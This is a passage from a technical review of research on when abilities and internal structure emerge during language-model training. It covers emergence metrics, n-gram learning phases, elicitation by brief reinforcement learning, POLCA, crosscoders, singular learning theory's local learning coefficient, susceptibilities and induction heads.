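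They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which people had claimed many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the claims depended on one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a rule that gave a point only when the right option had the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in score under the second rule disappeared when the team instead used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also produced apparent emergence in small image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

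The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints, so a sudden rise in exact-match accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. However, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Exact match can show when a model becomes useful for addition, while a per-token score is better for dating the start of learning.

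### Jumps that survive a better score

The main reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems), all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the exams, the threshold still appeared when the team measured performance by the Brier score or the probability of the right answer.

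This is good evidence that some abilities start late. It is weaker evidence that they appear in jumps, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2. Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, which is enough to make extrapolation from earlier checkpoints fail. Their threshold also may not apply to other models, since all of theirs used the same data and architecture. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which two models had the same average predictive accuracy on text but very different abilities after a change in the data.

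A flat stretch in a performance curve can hide changes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) sorted test questions by difficulty and compared models of increasing scale. Performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. At first these changes cancelled out, so overall performance barely changed. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began its second rise. An investigator who plots only overall performance would miss the earlier changes and date the onset too late.

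The evidence for abrupt change is stronger at the level of single examples. Chang and colleagues saw sudden shifts in surprisal, a continuous measure, so a pass/fail threshold cannot have created them. The shifts also recurred across runs. An example's surprisal curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to 99.93% of other curves. Each run used a different data order, so the text in a particular batch cannot explain the shared shifts. Chang and colleagues infer that some things become learnable only after the model has learned others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary.

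An abrupt change in behaviour does not show that the model's internals changed abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on the same function, and their combined effect produced a sharp change in behaviour. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, accuracy on new problems can stay near chance for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the circuit responsible was growing the whole time. According to the survey, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and nobody yet knows which of the others reflect a real reorganisation inside the model.

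*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends some sensible steps before claiming that a behaviour appeared suddenly: using a continuous score, separating easy from hard questions, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that changed earlier. Removing the worked examples matters because, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes, some apparent new abilities may come from a general improvement in using examples.

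### From single words to longer sequences

The best-established timetable in language-model training is for how much context a model's predictions reflect. Researchers measure this by comparing the model with n-gram models, which predict words from counts in a corpus. A unigram model uses only how common each word is. A bigram model uses the previous word, so its probability for "iguana" after "that" is the count of "that iguana" divided by the count of "that". A 5-gram model uses the previous four words.

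*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models first come to resemble a unigram model and then a bigram model before moving on to subtler predictions. Chang and colleagues extended the sequence. In their five runs, predictions were most like a unigram model's at about step 1,000 and then peaked in similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order. The text the models generated changed too:

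| Step | Tokens seen | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | random tokens |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 99.8% of tokens are "the", a comma or a full stop |
| 1,000 | 33 million | stock phrases; 86.5% of completions include "of the first" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | mostly coherent sentences; 10.8% of completions are repetitive |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | text that fits the prompt better; 6.0% are repetitive |
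| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | several coherent sentences in a row; 4.7% are repetitive |

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested whether this order occurs in only one model design. The team used 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on two collections of English text. Most were transformers, the usual design for language models, but the team also trained Mamba and RWKV models. Every model went through the same order, from unigrams to 5-grams.

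N-gram probabilities overlap, since a common word is also likely to follow many particular words. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a single regression that predicts a model's probability for a word from the word's frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context. At first the weights on frequency and meaning rose sharply. Then the weight on frequency fell relative to the weight on 5-gram probability, and finally all the weights stabilised. When the weight on frequency peaked, the three factors explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. Later they explained less, especially in the largest models, but never less than half.

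The order of the stages is much more stable than their dates. Larger Pythia models generally reached each stage earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller came first. The dates also differ when measured in tokens instead of steps. Chang's models were most similar to each other at almost exactly their unigram peak. If the same is true of Pythia, the phases Fehlauer and colleagues found put its unigram peak near step 256, or about half a billion tokens. Chang's models reached theirs after four times as many steps but about one-sixteenth as many tokens, because each of their steps covered far less text. The claim that models learn word frequencies by step 1,000 is therefore specific to one training set-up.

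Small models end up matching 5-grams almost as well as large ones do, but their predictions stay closer to simple word frequencies. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that induction heads also appear only after the bigram stage.

There is a plausible explanation for the order. Longer patterns are rarer and their statistical traces fainter, so a model needs more text to distinguish them from chance. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) works this out for an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. If each symbol can expand in $m$ ways, the training time needed to learn the rules at level $\ell$ is

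$$\tau_\ell \propto m^{\ell+1}$$

With $m = 8$, each deeper level takes eight times as long to learn as the one before. Real language isn't divided into such tidy levels, so the formula can't date when a model learns something from English, but it shows why models would learn simple statistics first whatever their architecture. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that any model trained to predict the next word must pass through these stages. Their evidence is weakest outside transformers, where the models had at most 169 million weights and saw about 2 billion tokens.

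A model's outputs can match a 5-gram model's predictions without the model counting 5-grams, and Chang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same surprisal at two checkpoints by different strategies. A more specific test can sometimes separate the strategies. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that OLMo 2 models comparing two entities relied first on frequency, then on position in the prompt. The 32-billion-weight model switched to a correct method at about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model at about 1 trillion, but the two smaller models never did.

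### Abilities the test fails to elicit

A late date can also mean that the test failed to bring out an ability the model already had. This is common with multiple-choice exams. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of asking what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In the lettered form, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the model must produce "B". In the completion form, the prompt gives no options, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to "iron", "basalt" and the other answers.

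Early checkpoints and small base models often can't use the letters, so they have to be tested in the completion form. Strong models do better with letters. On one science exam, Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model has published scores of 60% in the completion form and 79% in the lettered form. A history based on lettered questions may therefore show when a model learned to use the format, the skill that differed between Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs. A continuous score does not solve this problem, because a model that cannot connect letters to options may give each letter about a quarter of the probability, however much of the subject it has learned. Du and colleagues partly address this. Their models improved from the start of training on a reading test with a similar prompt format, so the format alone probably did not keep them at chance on the exams.

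*Arabic Stable LM* (2024) likewise found the completion form more reliable for tracking progress during pretraining. It needs a correction, however, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. One remedy is to compare the probability of an answer $a$ after the question $q$ with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", written $u$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$$

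This removes the advantage of answers that the model would favour whatever the question.

A short burst of training may reveal an ability that changing the prompt does not. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight model 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the ordinary test before this training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

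The training might have taught the skill instead of revealing it. Comparing checkpoints partly addresses this objection. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, 500 steps of rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, the same procedure raised it by 79.5 points from a starting accuracy of 2.5%. So the 500 steps were not enough on their own, and the model must have acquired something between the two checkpoints that let it learn quickly.

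Mao and colleagues also replaced the reward with a coin toss, which carries no information about which answers are right. Applied at the end of pretraining, this produced an average gain of only 4.3 points. Applied after just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the next stage, which uses more selective data, it produced an average gain of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs reached 59% or more. But the effect was erratic across twelve mid-training checkpoints, with the average change ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

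In the most telling experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Nonsense questions with random rewards cannot teach arithmetic, so the checkpoint must already have had most of what it needed to solve the problems. The researchers allow that the training may only have taught the model a more reliable way of producing answers, but even then the ordinary test would have understated what the model could already do.

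An investigator should therefore give one date for when a model first shows an ability unaided and another for when a fixed amount of prompting or training first brings it out, and should state that amount. The second date also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, rewarding correct answers took OLMo 2 to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic.

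## Detecting changes no test was written for

A test can show when a behaviour emerged during training only if it measures that behaviour, so investigators have to suspect the behaviour first. Nobody would have thought to count mentions of goblins at every checkpoint of GPT-5.1. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search the training record for moments when something changed, so that they can then investigate what it was.

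### How jumps can hide in a smooth curve

Chang's team found that the average loss can fall smoothly while the loss on single tokens jumps. In 2023 Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark offered an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that predicting text depends on a huge number of separate skills, that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose the share of tokens that need the $k$th skill, $p_k$, shrinks as a power of $k$. Then the avoidable loss that remains after $n$ skills also shrinks as a power:

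$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(n) - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can avoid. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth skill removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable loss, which might show up as a step in the curve. The hundredth removes about 1% and the thousandth about 0.1%. These later skills are learned just as abruptly, but their effect on the average loss is too small to notice. Michaud and colleagues showed this by training a small network on many artificial tasks, some much more common than others. The network learned each task abruptly, while its average loss fell smoothly.

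However, language skills may not come in separate units, since many gradual improvements would also add up to a smooth loss curve. To find out, researchers have to look at the losses on individual tokens, not just the average. They could group tokens whose losses fall at the same time, assuming that these tokens depend on the same skill. But one token may depend on several skills, each learned at a different time. Michaud's team called such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that many genes influence.

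### Separating skills by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method meant to separate the skills a model uses to predict a single token. POLCA divides each change in a token's loss among directions in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. If a skill comes from movement in one direction, the loss on all the tokens that need it should fall along that direction at the same time, regardless of how movement in other directions affects them.

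The first step is to choose the directions. At regular checkpoints, the researchers find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and add any that their collection does not already cover. Then, for each example $x$, direction $b$ and interval between checkpoints, they calculate

$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \text{a curvature correction}$$

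The first factor is the slope of the loss on $x$ along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.05, this movement accounts for a 0.1 decrease in the loss. Adding up these amounts over training gives a loss curve for each example along each direction. The researchers drop directions along which the average loss rose, and tokens whose loss rose along a given direction. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining curves by shape.

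The first test of POLCA used a 9-million-weight model learning to add three-digit numbers. The goal was to find the skill of carrying a one without any labels for it. Clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best of these clusters, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, only slightly above the 45% rate for two random digits. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% of the tokens did.

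The team also reports that 35.5% of POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough, one that began after the overall loss curve flattened at about step 1,000. Clusters of ordinary loss curves had none. This count is weaker evidence than the result on carrying, because they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point.

The researchers kept 26 directions in a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, and 22 of them had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. In one cluster, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. These clusters are less certain than the carries because a description had to fit only 70% of a cluster and the researchers refined the descriptions by hand.

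POLCA is hard to use on published models. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps, whereas most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Finding the sharpest directions also takes a lot of compute in large networks. The researchers think directions that take less compute to find would work nearly as well, but they have tested only small models.

### Hidden states and shared features

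Another approach looks at the weights and ignores the examples. A hidden Markov model treats a series of measurements as the visible effects of a system moving between a few unseen states. In 2023 Hu, Chen, Saphra and Cho applied it to training in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, and van der Wal's team later used the method on PolyPythias. Hu's team took many runs of the same design and computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint. If $z_t$ is the list of statistics at checkpoint $t$ and $s_t$ is the unseen state, the model gives the whole sequence the probability

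$$p(z_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) = p(s_1)\,p(z_1\mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,p(z_t\mid s_t)$$

Fitting a hidden Markov model to the training runs gives the typical statistics of each state and the chance of moving from one state to another. Hu and colleagues found that some runs took detours through states that others skipped, and that the runs with detours converged more slowly.

Someone has to compare the checkpoints before and after a change to work out what the states mean. The method will also miss any change that doesn't affect the chosen statistics, which probably includes the learning of most small skills.

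Crosscoders give more interpretable results. They work on activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another as it reads a text. A crosscoder is a small extra network that describes the activations of several checkpoints using one shared list of features. If $a_t$ is the activation at checkpoint $t$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t E_t a_t + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_t = D_t f + c_t$$

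where $f$ lists the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{a}_t$ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts the matrices $E_t$ and $D_t$ and the constants $b$ and $c_t$ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most features at zero for any given text.

Each feature has its own column in $D_t$ at every checkpoint. If the column is nearly zero at step 1,000 and large at step 2,000, the feature formed between those steps. If the column later changes direction, the model has changed how it represents that feature. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues applied crosscoders to pretraining and found that most features began to form around one point in training and that more complex ones formed later. The pressure to use few features can shrink a weak feature's column to zero, so a feature may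 have formed earlier than the crosscoder shows.

### Why many weight settings compute the same function

Developmental interpretability takes a more theoretical approach, based on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. The research organisation Timaeus leads this programme.

The theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Suppose an input $x$ is multiplied by two weights, $a$ and $b$, so that the output is $abx$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged, and if $b$ is zero, $a$ can take any value. Statisticians call a model regular if each function has only one setting of the weights and moving the weights in any direction changes the function to first order. They call all other models, including neural networks, singular.

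The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures how much of this freedom a particular solution has. Consider all the nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the solution. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the set is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, changes to the two weights can cancel out, so the set is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. In general, each direction in which the loss rises as a square adds $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$, each direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds $\tfrac14$, and an unused direction adds nothing. A regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$.

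Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, warn against the common description of a low LLC as a flat or broad valley. A loss of $100w^2$ is much steeper than $w^2$, yet both have an LLC of $\lambda = \tfrac12$. The LLC also stays the same under any smooth change in how one writes the weights, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

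### When a more complex solution wins

The LLC matters because of its role in Bayesian learning, an idealised procedure that gives every setting of the weights a probability. The probability rises for settings that predict the data well, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. After $n$ examples, the total probability of a region $U$ of weight space is proportional to

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

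where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples and $\varphi$ is the probability that each setting had before any data arrived. Settings contribute little once their loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than $1/n$. By the volume rule, the settings within that margin occupy a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. So $Z_n$ is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

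$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Free energy has one term that penalises inaccuracy and another that penalises complexity, and the inaccuracy term grows faster as data is added. A complex, accurate solution can therefore become more probable than a simple, less accurate one.

If solution A has loss 0.51 and $\lambda = 5$, and solution B has loss 0.50 and $\lambda = 15$, their free energies are equal when $0.01n = 10 \ln n$, or $n/\ln n = 1{,}000$. This happens at about 9,100 examples.

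| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 544.5 | 603.6 | about 10²⁵ to 1 for A |
| 9,000 | 4,635.5 | 4,636.6 | 3 to 1 for A |
| 10,000 | 5,146.1 | 5,138.2 | 2,700 to 1 for B |
| 20,000 | 10,249.5 | 10,148.6 | about 10⁴³ to 1 for B |

Neither solution changes during this process. The switch is sudden because probability depends exponentially on free energy, and it is a phase transition in the sense used in singular learning theory. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of $\varphi$, so the date it gives for the switch is approximate. If $\varphi$ favoured A by a factor of 22,000, the switch would happen about 1,100 examples later.

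### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the LLC of a large network exactly. The standard method estimates it by taking random samples of weights near the checkpoint $w^*$ and seeing how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The sampler starts at $w^*$. At each step it moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss affects the steps, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. In a direction where the loss rises with the square of the distance from $w^*$, the noise raises the loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives one half, the direction's correct contribution to $\lambda$.

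Hoogland and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. If the steps are too large, the loss explodes, and if they are too small, the estimate has not settled when the walk ends. If the pull is too weak, the sampler escapes to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier in training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives rules for rejecting settings, such as rejecting them when separate walks from the same checkpoint level off at different losses.

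The theory also doesn't cover a network in the middle of training, because the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss and such a network is not at one. Hoogland's team got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they call the reason an open problem.

LLC estimates from finished models seem to reflect complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compressed Pythia models in several ways, such as storing their weights less precisely, and found a close correlation between the estimated LLC and how well a model compressed.

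### Stages in two small transformers

The main evidence that the LLC can reveal development comes from two small models that Hoogland's team trained. One was a language model with 3 million weights. The researchers estimated its LLC throughout training, which took about 200 hours on one processor, and smoothed the resulting curve. They marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model within each stage. The paper's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, gives the change in loss and LLC for each stage:

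| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predictions come to match word-pair frequencies |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer phrases; use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads; better use of earlier text |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | nothing significant |

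The second model was a transformer with 50,000 weights that learned linear regression. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best single guess. By step 40,000 it could infer the rule from the examples. Its LLC then fell for 280,000 steps, while the model got better on typical inputs and worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero during this period, which may explain part of the fall.

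The first four language-model stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds. In the regression model, the method found four boundaries. Simpler statistics based on curvature showed only one of them, although two were already visible in the loss.

These stages are broad, and the second one in the language model lasts 5,600 steps. Their boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level. The paper's title includes the word "Drives", but the experiments show only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the models. The idea that training moves to ever more complex solutions also doesn't explain why the LLC sometimes falls. The free energy formula allows a fall if the loss stays the same or improves, but the researchers say they have no full theory of these stages.

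### From whole models to heads and tokens

A single LLC value for the whole network doesn't show which part changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refined the method by varying the weights of one attention head at a time while holding the rest of a 3-million-weight language model fixed. Heads with similar jobs had similar LLC curves, and heads that started out alike separated into recognisable types during training. The team also measured the loss on particular kinds of data to find out what each head had specialised in, which led them to a previously undescribed circuit for common multi-word phrases.

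Later work measures how each component responds to individual tokens. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the text $x$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of $C$ vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance, taken over the sampler's random settings, measures how much the two quantities move together and estimates how $C$ would respond if the training data contained slightly more examples like this one. Tokens that the model predicts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities across all its heads.

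In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in the 14-million-weight Pythia model and found 510 interpretable clusters. Full stops used as decimal points, for example, fell into different clusters from those that ended sentences. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Half of them matched features that a more established method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a larger Pythia model. The other half could be structure that autoencoders miss or an artefact of the clustering, and the comparison doesn't show which.

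This study looked at a finished model, so it does not show when anything developed during training. But it found many clusters that could be traced back through training, without anyone having to specify them in advance. According to Gordon and colleagues, a model's response to a pattern should be close to zero until the model develops structure for that pattern, so measuring the clusters at earlier checkpoints could show when each began to matter.

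### Predictions made before training

One objection to all this work is that researchers find a bend in a curve and then search for an event to match it. Something is always changing during training, so they will usually find one. Hoogland's team accepts that someone still has to interpret a change after the LLC reveals it. A better answer is to predict what a change in the data will do and then train new models to test the prediction.

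Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this by running susceptibilities in reverse. If $\chi$ gives the change in a model's structure, $d\mu$, that follows from a small change in the data, $dh$, then one can solve for the data that should produce a desired structure:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh \quad\Rightarrow\quad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is a form of inverse that also works for matrices that are not square. In the 3-million-weight language model, the calculation picked out tokens to emphasise or ignore in order to speed up or prevent induction heads, and training new models that way had the predicted effects.

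Their harder test used the bracket task from Li's team, in which the counting and nesting rules both fit the training data perfectly. When two rules have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC, so the researchers looked for examples that would change one rule's LLC more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two useful kinds of string.

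The first kind would nest properly except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, so adding them to the training data gives no evidence about which rule to learn. As predicted, adding them raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution about the same. The researchers then trained 100 new models on data enriched with these strings, and all 100 learned the counting rule. On strings where the two rules disagree, average accuracy, as scored by the nesting rule, fell from 31% to 0.4%.

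The second kind of string was supposed to favour nesting by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Accuracy did rise, to 50%, but the strings had instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, and by more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their formula, which assumes tiny changes to the data, doesn't hold for changes this large. The difference in LLC predicted the outcome for both kinds of string, but susceptibilities predicted the changes in LLC only for the first.

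*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's average reward and the best possible, and proves a similar free energy formula under certain conditions. The formula predicts that agents move in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

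They tested this with a simulated mouse searching for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, picking up the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change regret fell sharply and the LLC rose. In the last phase the LLC drifted down in every run although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so a change in the LLC doesn't always mean that behaviour has changed. The grid is also simple enough that the stages are obvious from regret alone.

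Researchers have begun to use these tools on larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to removing biases from reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. It runs the sampler on a reward model with 9 billion weights.

### Does enough structure form in phase transitions?

The researchers who launched developmental interpretability in 2023 hypothesised that enough of what a network knows, though not necessarily all of it, forms in phase transitions to make transitions a good framework for interpretability. There is also a safety argument for focusing on transitions, even if most learning is gradual. Evaluators most need to know about sudden changes because these may give no warning, whereas people can watch a gradual change and extrapolate from it.

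The hypothesis requires training to behave like Bayesian learning, and it is not obvious that it does. The posterior covers all weight settings at once and can shift from one region to another without crossing the space between. Gradient descent moves a single setting along a path, so it may get stuck near a worse solution if it has no downhill route to a better one, whatever their free energies.

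Researchers in the programme reply that the same loss landscape shapes both Bayesian learning and gradient descent. In small autoencoders, which compress and then rebuild their input, researchers have seen rapid transitions in both processes, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. Wang and Murfet also count their retraining results as evidence, since they used Bayesian quantities to predict what gradient descent would do. They still call the link a hypothesis, and Elliott's team calls it an open challenge. The toy experiments make the link plausible for networks with a few competing solutions, but these are much simpler than a language model with thousands of skills.

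A second problem is that the LLC detects only large changes. In Hoogland's language model, 79% of the total fall in loss happens in the first two stages. If Michaud's account is right, the model acquired many separate skills during those stages, and the LLC curve shows none of them individually. Hoogland and colleagues expect the method to reveal only "macroscopic" changes, and think changes in larger models may be more gradual.

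The most demanding test so far comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They asked whether the geometry around a model's weights shows when a known circuit forms. They first used interventions alone to identify 26 components that help the 1-billion-weight Pythia model close brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 main components, including the attention heads, at all 154 checkpoints.

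The standard sampler moved each weight away from the checkpoint by several times the weight's normal size, enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this overwhelmed the effect of the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where predictions stayed almost the same. In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the remaining correction was typically 0.03%. This weakens the case for the theory, whose main advantage is supposed to be that it captures more than curvature.

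Changes in curvature tracked changes in each component's importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's own history with the typical history of all components. Most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model, which can't show where or when a particular mechanism formed. Other measures were more specific to each component, though one, a count of the directions in which the loss rises steeply, barely tracked the circuit's growth. On ordinary text containing brackets, the match between geometry and importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

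The standard sampler may be useful for detecting changes even where it does not measure the LLC. In one case, its far-ranging estimates tracked the development of an internal record of how far back the last open bracket was, and none of the local measures did.

The study covers one model and one artificial task, which the model learned only partially and gradually, so it was a poor place to look for a sharp transition. Still, the programme's hypothesis lacks good support in models of realistic size. The most useful evidence would come from researchers using the geometry in a large model to predict that a mechanism has formed, and in which components, before anyone has tested for the behaviour.

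## Testing whether an early change caused a later behaviour

Researchers often find that a change inside a model coincides with a change in its behaviour. The timing alone doesn't show that the internal change produced the behaviour, because both may have a common cause. In the Pythia models, for example, induction heads form at about the time the learning rate peaks, so a behaviour that appears then could be due to either.

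The usual test is ablation, which means removing the component from the finished model and seeing whether the behaviour suffers. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows only that the model needs the component at that checkpoint. The behaviour may have begun without it. Ablation can also make an idle component look essential if it is entangled with others, or make a working component look idle if others do the same job.

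Four stronger tests make use of the training run:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component at every checkpoint | when the model depends on it | whether the behaviour would have developed without it |
| Suppress it while training continues | that the model learns the behaviour less well without it | whether the suppression changed something else too |
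| Make it form earlier | that the timing of the behaviour depends on it | whether the change also helped other mechanisms |
| Hold part of it fixed during training | which parts limit the development of the rest | whether the parts develop the same way when left alone |

Removing a component needs only saved checkpoints. The other tests need new training runs, so researchers have mostly tried them on small models.

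### Induction heads and in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) is the best-known attempt to show that an early change in training caused a later behaviour. It argues that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next.

Induction heads make token B more probable after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the probability of "sat". They do this for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore look for these heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice, because knowledge of language doesn't help predict it. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first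 time and makes it more probable.

The rule requires two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds a record of the preceding token to each token's representation, so the representation of "sat" includes the information that "cat" came just before it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat" because its record matches, and copies it to the output. Olsson and colleagues explain that a single layer cannot do this because a head compares the current token only with the token it might attend to, and has no information about the one before that. GPT-2 seems to also use another method, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "cat" and the induction head attends to the token after it.

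The team measured in-context learning as the average loss at token 500 minus the average loss at token 50, so a more negative score means earlier text helps more. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 below the loss at token 50. By about 5 billion tokens the gap was roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had its only visible bump then. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

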